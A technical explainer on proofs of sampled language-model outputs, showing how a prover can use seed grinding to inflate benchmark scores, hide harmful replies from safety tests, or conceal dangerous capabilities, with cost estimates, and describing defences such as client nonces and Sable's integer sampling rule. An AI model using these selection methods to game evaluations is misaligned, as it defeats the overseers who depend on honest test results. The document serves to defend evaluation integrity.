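# Verifiable randomness and seed grinding in proofs of sampled language model outputs

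## Sampled replies and what a proof of inference leaves open

Verifiable inference lets the operator of a language model show others which model produced a given reply. Without it, a customer who sends a prompt to a hosted model has to trust the operator about which model replied, and an outside evaluator cannot confirm that the model it tested is the one the public gets. Cryptographic proofs can settle both questions without trust in the operator. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented a system for producing such proofs, FlashProve. A provider using it commits to a model and then proves that this model produced each response.

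Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can give many different replies to the same prompt. A proof can establish that a reply is one of these and still leave the operator free to choose the random numbers behind it. The operator can then practice seed grinding, which means generating, say, a hundred replies, keeping the one it likes best and issuing a valid proof for it. Seed grinding does the most damage when replies are scored, as in a safety test or a benchmark. The remedy is verifiable randomness, which means random numbers whose origin outsiders can check and which no party could have picked to suit itself.

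### From logits to a token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000 entries. A higher logit means a likelier token. To get probabilities from the logits z, the software divides them by a temperature T, exponentiates and rescales so that everything adds up to one:

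p_j = exp(z_j / T) / Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

In a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the token probabilities at temperature T = 1 are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. At T = 0.5 they become 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%, and as T approaches zero the top token's probability approaches 100%. That limit is greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token and so involves no randomness. Nucleus (top-p) sampling removes the least likely tokens. With p = 0.9 at T = 1, the first two tokens together hold 91% of the probability, so the software drops the third and rescales the others to about 73% and 27%.

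To make the draw, one can lay the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, pick a random point u, and select the token whose stretch contains it. In the example at T = 1, u = 0.70 falls in the second token's stretch, which runs from 0.665 to 0.910. After the nucleus cut, the first token's stretch extends to 0.73, so the same u selects the first token. The outcome depends on the decoding settings as well as u, so a verifier has to know those settings.

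The model then appends the chosen token to the text and starts again. The vLLM project (2026), which develops serving software, describes this left-to-right loop as the baseline for most serving systems. A 500-token reply takes 500 draws, each conditional on the earlier ones.

Computers rarely use fresh physical randomness for all these draws. A pseudorandom function (a keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key) stretches one short string, the seed r, into as many values of u as the reply needs. Anyone who has the weights W, the prompt x, the settings and the seed can then repeat the whole process and should arrive at the same reply y:

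y = F(W, x, r)

With ordinary floating-point arithmetic, a model may not give the same reply twice, even with the same prompt and seed. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) explains that results shift with the batch a request lands in and the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and that one changed token affects every token after it. Systems that prove exact replies therefore use integer arithmetic for both the model and the sampling rule.

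### Provers, verifiers and commitments

The prover runs the model and issues the proof, and the verifier checks it. A proof system is sound if a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) defines a proof system as zero-knowledge if the proof convinces the verifier without revealing anything beyond itself. This property allows a company to prove things about weights that it keeps secret.

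A commitment ties the proof to a particular model. The prover publishes a short value computed from the weights, and from then on cannot pass off other weights as the committed ones. The commitment can also hide the weights. It does not prove that they are the weights of the advertised model, which someone has to establish separately.

Many proofs are first designed as an exchange between a prover and a verifier. The prover commits to the details of a computation, and the verifier replies with a random challenge, such as which parts to inspect. Fiat-Shamir is a standard way to remove this exchange. The prover derives each challenge itself by hashing everything it has sent so far, which produces a single file that anyone can check later. These challenges are separate from the randomness used in sampling, though the two are easily confused. The challenges determine how the verifier tests the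 computation, while the sampling seed determines which reply the computation produces.

### A seed that merely exists

Suppose the prover has published a commitment C and proves the following about a prompt x and a reply y:

There are weights W that match C, and a seed r, such that y = F(W, x, r).

If r stands for all the random numbers used to generate the reply, the statement is true of every reply with non-zero probability. If r is instead a 256-bit seed, a reply of probability q comes from roughly q × 2^256 seeds. Even a short answer that the model almost never gives therefore comes from an enormous number of seeds, but a particular thousand-token essay may be so improbable that no seed produces it. This limit does little to protect the verifier, because a prover who wants a good score can use any reply that the grader passes. If a twentieth of the model's replies would pass, the prover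 finds one after about twenty tries on average.

Revealing the seed does not help much either. The verifier can then confirm that the seed produces the reply, but cannot tell from the proof whether the prover tried that seed first or after ten thousand others.

The verifier needs the statement to include a second clause specifying where r came from. A public rule must compute r from named inputs, and the prover must be unable to choose at least one of them or predict it while it can still change the others. Solberg's system, Sable, has a clause of this kind. Its seed is a hash of a 256-bit nonce (a fresh random string used once) from the client, the commitment to the weights, a hash of the prompt, and the decoding policy. Sable's integer model is deterministic, so exactly one reply is valid once those inputs are fixed, though the prover can still decline to answer.

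Solberg also includes the stopping rule in the statement being proved, which requires the reply to end only at a designated stop token or at the maximum length. Otherwise any opening part of a valid reply would also be valid, and the server could cut an answer short. For scoring purposes, freely choosing where to stop is much like freely choosing the seed, because both let the server pick from several provable replies.

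### What current systems check

Few recent systems go as far as Sable on this point, and some earlier work did not address it. Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *zkGPT*, proved inference of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in under 25 seconds. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, describe zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token. Their own system covers every generated token of a reply from GPT-2 or Gemma 3.

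FlashProve operates on a much larger scale. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that it handles Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, at about 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU, and that checking the proof of a 1,024-token request takes about 17 seconds. Its claims about token choice are narrower. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof under the default policy checks one token, the greedy successor of a window of text. An optional policy checks every token of a stored reply against a criterion looser than greedy choice. Neither policy checks sampling, and a truncated reply verifies as a shorter reply. This description comes from a competitor, but anyone can download and inspect the software. If it is right, the optional policy lets the prover choose wherever the criterion admits more than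 one token, because no seed constrains the choice.

Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, build on DeepProve's code and set greedy token selection in the configuration of the model they prove. The title refers instead to sampling which parts of the computation to prove. Their protocol, Sampled Layerwise Proofs, divides the computation into chunks and proves only the two at the ends and a random selection of the others. In a run with Llama-2-70B, it proved five chunks out of 163. This saves a great deal of work but reduces certainty, because a single corrupted interior chunk has only a 3 in 161 chance of being selected for proof.

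Sable proves that a complete reply was produced by temperature sampling with randomness from the client's nonce. On one workstation-class GPU, it proves 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 64 layers, in 92.5 seconds. Sable's decoding policy includes a temperature, a maximum length and the stop tokens, but no nucleus cut-off. The proof is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that a client could reconstruct every weight from about 19,000 proofs. For now, Sable therefore suits only models whose weights are public.

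A fourth arrangement checks the sampling rule without fixing the seed. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a separate project despite its name, spot-checks temperature and nucleus sampling in floating point, as a service actually performs them, with a secret sampling key that the provider has committed to in advance. The sampling noise depends on a nonce from the client, but also on one that the provider adds for each attempt. A provider who dislikes a reply can therefore draw a new server nonce and generate again. Song lists this among the things the system does not protect against.

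The omission makes sense because Song targets providers who save money by running a cheaper model or skipping layers, whereas grinding takes extra computation. In an evaluation, however, a developer may willingly pay for fifty runs to report the best one. Song's default settings also let a provider replace just under half of the generated tokens in every response and still pass. That would be an awkward way to save money, but it gives someone ample room to edit answers toward a better score. Lowering Song's thresholds from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the number of spot checks per proof from 315 to 2,073 and increases the work of proving about 6.6-fold.

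### Greedy decoding as a way out

Evaluators could avoid seed grinding by asking for greedy decoding, since at temperature zero there is no seed to grind. Solberg notes that the nonce then plays no role, and that a server may store the proof for a repeated prompt and replay it harmlessly. Greedy decoding is a good choice for checking whether the server ran the model it committed to.

Greedy decoding is a poor way to measure how a model behaves in use if the deployed service samples. Suppose a model refuses each of a thousand harmful requests with probability 60% and otherwise complies, and the first token determines which. Greedy decoding always picks the refusing token, so it produces no harmful replies, while users of the sampled service would get about 400. If the percentages were reversed, greedy decoding would produce a thousand harmful replies, while users would get about 600. A greedy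 score can therefore be too low or too high, and the evaluator can't tell which from the score alone.

Greedy decoding is even less useful for measuring rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in one reply out of a hundred, 300 independent samples have about a 95% chance of showing it at least once, and more samples would give a more precise estimate of the rate. Three hundred greedy runs on the same prompt all give the same reply. Evaluators do vary the prompts, but this measures how often the greedy reply is dangerous across prompts, which doesn't tell them how often a given user would get a dangerous reply.

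A greedy reply also depends on which version of the model produces it. Provable systems generally run an integer version, which does not always agree with the original about which token is likeliest. On WikiText-2, a standard collection of encyclopedia text, the top token of Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B matches that of the usual 16-bit model at 86.3% of positions. Lim and Yong found agreement of just under 85% between their integer model and its floating-point reference. Greedy replies from the two versions can therefore diverge early and stay different. Benchmark scores seem to change less than wording does. For two Qwen3 models, Solberg's integer versions stayed within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The rounding is therefore tolerable for many purposes. The main problem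 with greedy decoding is that it doesn't show what the model would produce when sampled, and a proof cannot change that.

### Two meanings of "grinding"

Cryptographers use "grinding" in two nearly opposite senses, one of which is an attack: trying many inputs until a supposedly random value comes out favourably. Seed grinding is one example. Another is a search against Fiat-Shamir, where a prover that computes its own challenges can keep changing what it commits to until the challenges miss its cheating. Lim and Yong measured such a search on GPT-2. The attacker fabricates an intermediate value, commits to it, looks up which chunks it would have to prove, and starts over if the fabricated part is among them. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds, or 80 attempts a second. The commitments do not prevent this, because they only prevent changes to a value that somebody has already accepted, and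 nobody has accepted one during the search. Lim and Yong's remedy is to have an outside service record one commitment per request before the challenge becomes available.

Grinding in the other sense is a defence, better known as proof of work. The prover must find a number that gives a hash with a required run of zero bits before it can derive a challenge. An honest prover does this once, while an attacker has to repeat it for every challenge they want to try. Sable requires 30 bits of this work, about a billion hashes, before its final queries, and counts those 30 bits toward a total security level of about 103 bits.

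Neither proof of work nor a higher security level protects against seed grinding, because the prover never tries to prove anything false. It generates K replies by ordinary inference, keeps one, and computes the proof and its proof of work only for that reply. Solberg reports that a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. Sable's client nonce blocks the search, but in a system with similar proving times where the prover can choose the seed, it could generate about forty extra replies in the time it takes to produce the one proof it needs anyway.

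## How far choosing among seeds can move a score

A prover with K seeds may be able to pick the best one for each question, or it may have to pick one seed for a full run through all the questions. Picking for each question moves the score much further and usually takes less compute. In both cases the prover has to know which replies will score well. On a public benchmark it can look up the answers, and in a safety test it can usually tell a refusal from a harmful reply.

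### A seed for each question

Suppose the model answers a question correctly with probability p. All of K independent tries fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so a prover that keeps a correct reply whenever it finds one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 20%, ten tries give an 89% chance of at least one success. Researchers often report this chance openly as pass@K, where K is the number of attempts, and it is a reasonable measure of what a model can do with retries. But a prover can misreport it as pass@1, the score for a single attempt, and the proofs will still be valid.

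Questions differ in difficulty, so the formula has to be applied to each question before averaging. Take a benchmark of 200 questions, of which a model always gets 60 right, always gets 60 wrong, and gets the other 80 right half the time. Its true score is 50%. With two seeds per question, the prover can expect to get three quarters of the 80 uncertain questions right, which raises the score to 60%. With ten seeds it gets nearly all of them right, and the score is about 70%. More seeds hardly help after that, because the model never answers the remaining 60 correctly. Applying the formula to the 50% average would wrongly give 99.9% for ten seeds.

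Real tasks vary in a similar way. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested coding agents on SWE-Bench-Verified, 500 tasks that each require fixing a reported fault in real software. They ran every combination of model and settings ten times. One model, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of the tasks on a single attempt and 52.9% in at least one of five attempts. If every task had been equally hard for the model, the five-attempt figure would have been 88%. A prover free to choose among five seeds per task could still add 18.5 points to this model's score, far more than most new models gain over their predecessors.

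### One seed for a whole run

If one seed determines the whole run, a lucky answer to one question comes bundled with unlucky answers to others. The prover can then gain only from the variation in the total. For N questions with success probabilities p_i, the variance of a run's score is

σ² = (1/N²) Σ p_i (1 − p_i)

The term p_i(1 − p_i) is zero for a question the model always gets right or always gets wrong, and largest for one it gets right half the time. In the example, the 80 uncertain questions contribute 0.25 each, so σ² = 20/40,000 = 0.0005 and the standard deviation σ is 2.24 percentage points.

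*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) derives the same formula and points out that it holds only if the randomness is independent across questions. One seed can meet this condition if the software computes separate random numbers from it for each question. Solberg's batched proofs do this, using a single seed for several prompts but giving every token of every reply its own random value. If the software reuses the same numbers for each question, the results may be correlated, and the spread may be wider or narrower than the formula gives.

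Wang also separates this variation from the variation that comes from the choice of questions. A prover who grinds seeds can exploit only the variation between replies to the same question. This tends to be the larger of the two in comparisons between models at temperatures of 0.7 to 1. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, it dominated at a temperature of 0.8 but not at 0.2. Sampling at a low temperature therefore leaves the prover less to choose from, but it shares the main drawback of greedy decoding if the deployed service samples at a higher temperature.

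With enough uncertain questions, scores from repeated runs follow roughly a normal distribution. The expected gain from keeping the best of K runs is then σ times the expected maximum of K standard normal variables. Nobel (2023), in *Gaussian Extreme Values*, gives the bound

E[max] ≤ σ √(2 ln K)

The proof is short. Write X_1, …, X_K for the deviations of the K runs from the average score. For any positive s,

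exp(s·E[max]) ≤ E[exp(s·max)] ≤ Σ E[exp(s·X_i)] = K exp(s²σ²/2)

The first step uses the convexity of the exponential, and the second holds because the largest of several positive numbers cannot exceed their sum. Taking logarithms, dividing by s and setting s = √(2 ln K)/σ gives the bound. The bound does not require the runs to be independent. It is also a rough estimate of the gain for large K, but it is too high for small K. At K = 16, the bound is 2.35σ and the true value is 1.77σ.

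The table gives the expected scores in the 200-question example.

| K | Expected maximum of K standard normals | Score with the best whole run | Score with the best reply to each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 51.3% | 60.0% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 52.3% | 67.5% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 53.4% | 70.0% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 53.9% | 70.0% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 57.2% | 70.0% |

Choosing the best of 2, 16 or 1,000 whole runs adds about 1.3, 3.9 or 7.2 points, respectively. Going from 16 runs to 1,000 takes more than sixty times the work and adds only 3.3 points. A protocol that limits a prover to 16 runs instead of 1,000 still leaves more than half of the gain. This matters because a prover may keep a few choices even after a rule has fixed the seeds.

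Choosing the better of two seeds for each question raises the prover's expected score by 10 points, to 60%. If the prover can only retry whole runs, a score that high comes up about once in 230,000 tries. Choosing per question takes far less generation because two candidate replies to each of 200 questions can be combined in 2^200 ways, and the prover gets the best combination after generating only two runs' worth of text.

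If the evaluator keeps the answers secret, the prover has to select using a substitute for the real score, such as the score from its own grading model. When the prover selects among whole runs, the expected gain is then multiplied by the correlation between the substitute score and the real one. At a correlation of 0.5, the best of 16 runs adds about 2 points instead of 3.9.

Some direct evidence for how the gain grows with K comes from another area of machine learning. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured the benefit of reporting the best of several training seeds for random forests, a classical kind of classifier, on 1,965 datasets. It used AUC, which is 0.5 for a classifier that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. The paper reports average gains of 0.012 for 5 seeds, 0.016 for 10, 0.021 for 25, 0.024 for 50 and 0.026 for 100, and fits a logarithmic curve to them. The normal approximation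 fits about as well, with each gain between 0.0103 and 0.0107 times the expected maximum for that number of seeds. Logistic regression gained nothing, because its training gives the same result for every seed.

### Averaging several samples

An evaluator can reduce the gain from whole-run selection by asking for several replies to each question and averaging their scores. Four independent samples per question cut the variance to a quarter and halve the standard deviation, from 2.24 to 1.12 points in the example, so the best of 16 runs adds about 2.0 points. Each run also takes four times as much compute to generate. A prover with enough compute for 16 single-sample runs can generate only four of these, and the best of four adds about 1.2 points.

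The samples have to use different random numbers. In *Evaluation is All You Need*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested four sizes of DeepSeek's R1-Distill reasoning models on two mathematics competitions and a set of hard science questions, giving each question up to 16 tries under the same fixed seed. For the smallest model, the score stopped changing after the first try in 37 of 48 combinations of seed and benchmark, so the later tries added no information in those cases. Changing the seed moved the scores a good deal, and with certain seeds some small models matched or beat larger ones. With 64 tries per question and fresh seeds, repeating the entire evaluation changed the score by at most 1.4 points.

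Averaging over four samples doesn't help if the prover can choose the seed of every sample. For each sample, the prover keeps a correct reply if it can find one, so in the example with ten seeds per sample, the average is still about 70%.

### Measured variation between seeds

How much a prover could gain on an actual benchmark depends mostly on the number of questions. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small reasoning models with 20 seeds each. On AIME'24, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, each problem counts for 3.3 percentage points of accuracy, and accuracy varied by up to 15 points between seeds.

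In a second set of tests, Hochlehnert and colleagues used ten seeds on the smallest benchmarks and three on the others. More recent work gives comparable figures for larger benchmarks. *Jais 3* (2026) reports three runs of every benchmark for a family of Arabic-centred models, with only the seed changed. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than one point, but those on a benchmark with 100 questions varied much more. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) reports five runs of a 200-task benchmark, at a temperature of 0.5, for Qwen3-8B and two further-trained versions of it.

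The last column below multiplies each standard deviation by 1.54, the expected maximum for ten runs.

| Source | Model | Benchmark and number of questions | Runs | Standard deviation (points) | Expected gain from the best of 10 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hochlehnert and colleagues | R1-Distill-1.5B | AIME'24, 30 | 10 | 4.8 | 7.4 |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues | R1-Distill-1.5B | AMC'23, 40 | 10 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
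| Hochlehnert and colleagues | R1-Distill-1.5B | MATH500, 500 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| *Jais 3* | Jais 3 models | AA-LCR-Ar, 100 | 3 | up to 4.2 | up to 6.5 |
| *Never Stop Thinking* | Qwen3-8B and two variants | 200 tasks | 5 | 1–3 | 1.5–4.6 |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | Three coding models | SWE-Bench-Verified, 500 | 10 | 0.7–1.8 | 1.1–2.8 |

A standard deviation estimated from three runs is very rough, so the entries for MATH500 and AA-LCR-Ar could easily be off by half. Judging by the other entries, the 200-question example, at 2.24 points, is well within the normal range.

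Some of these gains are as large as the improvements researchers publish. R1-Distill-1.5B averages 28.7% on AIME'24, and FastCuRL, the same model with additional reinforcement learning, averages 36.3%. A prover who kept the best of ten runs of the original model could expect to report about 36% without training anything. Hochlehnert and colleagues concluded that most of the reinforcement-learning variants they tested were not meaningfully better than the original model, although one, DeepScaleR, showed a robust improvement.

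The ten runs in Bjarnason and colleagues' study also allow a check of the normal approximation. With one set of tools, the model Qwen3-32B averaged 23.9% with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Its best run scored 26.4%, which is 2.5 points above the average, compared with the 2.2 the formula gives. With another set of tools, DeepSWE-preview's best run was only 1.0 point above its average, compared with 1.5 from the formula. These gaps are about the right size, given that the formula gives an expected value and each gap comes from a single set of ten runs.

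An agent's score on a single task can vary far more between runs than its benchmark total. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office work in business software, describes an expense-reimbursement task on which an Opus and a Qwen model both reached 0.80 in their best runs. The Qwen model could not reproduce that score in its other runs. Anyone who saw only the best runs would have judged the two models equally good.

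### Making a model look safer or weaker

A prover can also choose seeds to remove bad replies. Suppose a safety test has 500 prompts and the model gives a harmful reply to each with probability 1%. An honest run contains five harmful replies on average. The probability of a run with none is 0.99^500, or 0.66%, so a prover that has to choose whole runs needs about 152 of them on average to find one with no harmful replies. If it grades replies as they come and abandons each run at the first harmful one, it needs about 15,100 replies in total, or as many as in 30 full runs.

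A prover that can choose a seed for each prompt can turn an ordinary result into a perfect one by generating about five extra replies in total, an average of 1.01 draws per prompt.

These figures assume that every prompt has the same 1% risk of a harmful reply. For a given average, this is the most favourable case for a prover who has to choose whole runs. If ten prompts produced harmful replies half the time and the rest never did, the average would still be 1%, but only one run in 1,024 would have no harmful replies. If five prompts always produced harmful replies, no run would be free of them. The normal approximation works poorly for such rare events, so one has to multiply the probabilities directly.

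In real models, the seed affects refusals more on some prompts than on others. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. Another model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. At a temperature of 1.0, between 12.6% and 23.6% of the prompts changed label from one seed to another, depending on the model. Some of these changes came from the labelling rather than the replies, but a prover free to choose seeds could still get refusals on many of the other prompts that changed. The instability was concentrated in certain topics. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the requests about copyrighted material were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm.

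Developers may also want a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out a cyberattack, if a high score would delay a release or bring new obligations. The prover then selects a failed reply whenever there is one. A task that the model completes with probability p appears as a success only if all K candidate replies succeed, which has probability p^K. In the 200-question example, choosing among ten seeds per question can lower the score from 50% to about 30%, or raise it to 70%.

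Asking for more attempts does not stop a prover from choosing seeds that hide an ability. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task 20% of the time. An evaluator who sees ten honest attempts has an 89% chance of seeing at least one success. But a prover who redraws the seed for each attempt until the model fails needs only 1.25 tries per attempt on average, and the evaluator then sees ten failures, each with a valid proof. The prover cannot hide an ability that the model shows every time, but evaluators of dangerous capabilities often care about much lower success rates.

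Bjarnason and colleagues report that DeepSWE-preview solved only 15.5% of the coding tasks in all of five attempts. By choosing among five replies per task, a prover could therefore present the same model as scoring anywhere from about 15.5% to 52.9%. A confidence interval can express the random error in a score from unselected replies, but an interval computed from selected replies will not reveal the selection.

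### What the search costs

The prover only has to prove the replies it keeps, so choosing the best of K whole runs takes K·G + P compute, where G is the compute needed to generate one run and P is the compute needed to prove it.

Solberg's measurements are enough for a rough estimate. For Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, Solberg's software generates 412 tokens per second on one GPU when it handles 32 requests at once, and proving a sequence of 4,096 tokens takes 121.8 seconds. The GPU rents for about $2.50 an hour. Suppose each of the 200 questions in the example has a short prompt and a 4,000-token reply. One run is then 800,000 tokens, which take 32 minutes and cost about $1.35. Proving it takes 6.8 hours and costs about $17. Proving therefore costs about as much as generating twelve or thirteen further runs. (The 41- to 50-fold ratio that Solberg reports comes from requests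 with long prompts and only 16 generated tokens, and GPUs process prompts much faster than they generate replies.)

In a system with similar costs but a seed of the prover's choosing, the prices would be roughly these:

| What the prover does | Tokens generated | Cost of generating | Total with one proved run | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One honest run | 0.8 million | $1.35 | $18 | 50% |
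| Best of 16 whole runs | 12.8 million | $22 | $39 | 53.9% |
| Best of 1,000 whole runs | 800 million | $1,350 | $1,370 | 57.2% |
| Up to 10 seeds per question | 3.3 million | $5.50 | $22 | 70% |

The last row is for a prover that stops as soon as it finds a correct reply. This cuts the number of replies from 2,000 to 820, of which 600 go to questions that the model never gets right. A prover that knows from earlier tests which questions these are can give up on them after one try, and then needs only about 280 replies. It gains 20 points for an additional cost of about 50 cents.

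Running agents takes far more compute. Bjarnason and colleagues used 25.58 billion tokens for 120 complete runs of SWE-Bench-Verified, or about 213 million per run. Choosing the best of 16 such runs would take 3.4 billion tokens and, at the largest standard deviation they measured, add about 3 points to the score. For most purposes that gain isn't worth the compute, but a developer with its own hardware and a release at stake might well think it is.

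## Making one random draw checkable

Before the prover's choice of seed can be removed, the draw has to be a fixed calculation in which the logits and a pseudorandom number determine exactly one correct token. If the definition left open the order of the vocabulary, or how to treat a number that falls exactly on a boundary, the prover could sometimes choose which of two tokens to prove.

### Inverse-CDF and Gumbel-max sampling

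Laying the probabilities end to end on a line is known as the inverse-CDF method, after the cumulative distribution function. The software takes the tokens in a fixed order and keeps a running total of their probabilities:

c_i = p_1 + p_2 + … + p_i

It then outputs the first token i with c_i > u, where u is uniform between 0 and 1. Token i is output with probability p_i because its stretch of the line has length p_i.

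Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and u = 0.62. The running totals are 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0, so the rule selects the second token. A top-p cut-off of 0.8 removes the third token and rescales the others to 0.625 and 0.375, so the same u now selects the first. Listing the tokens in reverse order without the cut-off would also select the token with probability 0.5, because the running totals would be 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0.

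The Gumbel-max method gives every token its own uniform number u_i. It turns each number into a noise term, g_i = −ln(−ln u_i), and outputs the token with the largest value of z_i/T + g_i. *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them* (2019) traces the idea to work by Gumbel in 1954.

One way to see why it works is to picture a race. Write w_i = exp(z_i/T), so that token i should have probability w_i / Σ w_k. The quantity t_i = −ln(u_i) / w_i is an exponentially distributed waiting time with rate w_i. Since z_i/T + g_i = −ln t_i, the token with the highest score is the one with the shortest wait. The probability that token i finishes first is

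∫ w_i exp(−w_i t) · Π_{k≠i} exp(−w_k t) dt = ∫ w_i exp(−t Σ w_k) dt = w_i / Σ w_k

with t running from zero to infinity. The first factor is the probability density of token i finishing at time t, and the product is the probability that all the others are still waiting. In the three-token example, the random numbers 0.30, 0.62 and 0.45 give waits of 2.41, 1.59 and 3.99, so the second token wins.

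Gumbel-max draws from unnormalized log-probabilities, so it never needs the sum of the exponentials (Huijben, Kool and colleagues, 2021, *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions*). Several processors can each find the winner in their own part of the vocabulary and then compare winners. *FlashSampling* (Ruiz, Qin and colleagues, 2026) used this property to merge sampling into the model's last matrix multiplication, which cut the time per output token by up to 10%. However, Gumbel-max needs one random number for every vocabulary entry, while the inverse-CDF method needs only one for the whole draw.

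The logarithms must also be accurate. Ruiz and colleagues tested a version that used the GPU's faster, approximate logarithm and division. They used a chi-square test, which compares how often each outcome occurs with how often it should. With 10 million samples, the test rejected the fast version (p = 0.0004) but did not reject the standard one (p = 0.90). Statistical accuracy isn't enough for verification, because the prover and verifier must arrive at the same token every time. The proof systems below therefore replace exponentials and logarithms with published tables of integers.

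### Sable's integer rule

Solberg's Sable uses the inverse-CDF method with whole numbers throughout. Its logits are integers in units of 1/256. For the token at position t, with z_max the largest logit, the rule is:

p_j = round(2^12 · exp(−(z_max − z_j) / (2^8 · T)))

Z = Σ p_j

u = the lowest 30 bits of BLAKE3(r, t)

w = ⌊u · Z / 2^30⌋

The correct token is the only y for which

Σ_{j<y} p_j ≤ w < Σ_{j≤y} p_j

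BLAKE3 is a fast hash function, and r is the seed, which depends on the client's nonce. The weights come from a published table of exponentials, with the most likely token always weighted 4,096 and the others proportionally less. Solberg recomputed every entry close to a rounding boundary in 60-digit arithmetic, so the table does not depend on the computer that produced it.

In the three-token example at T = 1, the second and third logits are 131 and 235 units below the first. The weights are 4,096, 2,455 and 1,636, so Z is 8,187. If u is 62% of 2^30, w is 5,075. The first token covers values of w from 0 to 4,095 and the second covers 4,096 to 6,550, so the second token is correct. The rounded weights give the three tokens probabilities of 50.03%, 29.99% and 19.98%, very close to the intended ones.

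### Rounding and rare tokens

Two rounding steps make these probabilities differ from the exact ones. The smaller error comes from using only 30 random bits. There are 2^30 possible values of u and Z possible values of w. Z rarely divides 2^30 evenly, so some values of w correspond to one more value of u than others do. The probability of any one w differs from 1/Z by less than 2^−30, which is a relative error below Z/2^30. In the example, the relative error is less than eight parts in a million.

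The error does not grow for tokens that cover many values of w. If a token has weight p and the tokens before it have total weight A, the number of u values that select it is

⌈(A + p) · 2^30 / Z⌉ − ⌈A · 2^30 / Z⌉

This always differs from the ideal number, p · 2^30 / Z, by less than one, so each token's probability is off by less than 2^−30, whatever its weight. Even if all 152,064 entries in Qwen2.5-32B's vocabulary had nonzero weight, their errors would add up to less than 0.015%.

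Rounding the weights themselves to whole numbers does much more harm to unlikely tokens:

| Probability relative to the likeliest token | Exact weight | Weight in the table | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 40.96 | 41 | +0.1% |
| 1/1,000 | 4.10 | 4 | −2% |
| 1/3,000 | 1.37 | 1 | −27% |
| 1/6,000 | 0.68 | 1 | +46% |
| 1/10,000 | 0.41 | 0 | −100% |

Any token whose exact weight is below one half gets weight zero. As Solberg notes, the rule can never produce a token that is less than about 2^−13 (1/8,192) times as probable as the most likely token.

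This hardly matters for an ordinary benchmark, but it can mislead someone measuring rare behaviour. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of starting its reply with a token that leads to a refusal, and complies only if it starts with another token, which has a probability of 1 in 10,000. That second token is about 1/9,500 as likely as the first, so Sable's rule excludes it. A service that samples at full precision would comply about 100 times in a million requests. An evaluator using Sable would see no such reply in a million samples and would normally conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 3 in a million, and taking more samples would only strengthen this false conclusion.

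The cut-off applies to single tokens, so Sable can still produce rare replies that result from several moderately unlikely choices. For example, four consecutive tokens with a probability of 10% each make a 1-in-10,000 reply, which Sable produces at nearly the right rate. If the deployed service uses nucleus sampling with p = 0.95, it already removes most of the tokens that Sable's table leaves out. If it doesn't, an evaluator can compute the logits, since Sable is for models with public weights, and add up the excluded probability.

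A finer table would lower the cut-off, but Sable has little room for one because it does its arithmetic modulo a prime slightly below 2^31, and Z can already reach 2^29.3 with the current table.

### How Sable proves the draw

The verifier knows r and computes u itself. The prover must prove that the rest of the calculation is correct, using arithmetic modulo a prime. Numbers wrap around when they reach the prime, so an equation can hold modulo the prime and still be false for ordinary integers. Each step therefore includes a check that its numbers are too small to wrap.

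The prover first shows that every pair (z_max − z_j, p_j) appears in the table of exponentials. The table contains no negative differences, so no logit can be larger than the claimed z_max. The prover must also identify a token whose logit equals z_max, so it can't claim a maximum that is too high. It then uses a sumcheck, a protocol that reduces a claim about a long sum to a claim about one random point. This establishes three totals: Z, the weight A of all tokens before y, and the weight P of y itself.

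The product u · Z can be almost 2^60, far too large for a single number in this system. The prover therefore does long multiplication in base 1,024, using three digits each for u and Z and six for their product, and proves that every digit and carry is correct. Dropping the last three digits of the product divides it by 2^30 and rounds down, which gives w.

What remains is to prove that A ≤ w < A + P. The prover computes two differences and shows that neither is negative:

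d_1 = w − A

d_2 = A + P − 1 − w

It does so by writing each difference as a pair of 15-bit numbers. A negative difference would wrap around to a value just below the prime, too large for such a pair. In the example, the second token has A = 4,096 and P = 2,455, so the differences are 979 and 1,475. A prover who claimed the first token would have A = 0 and P = 4,096, making the second difference −980, which no valid pair can represent.

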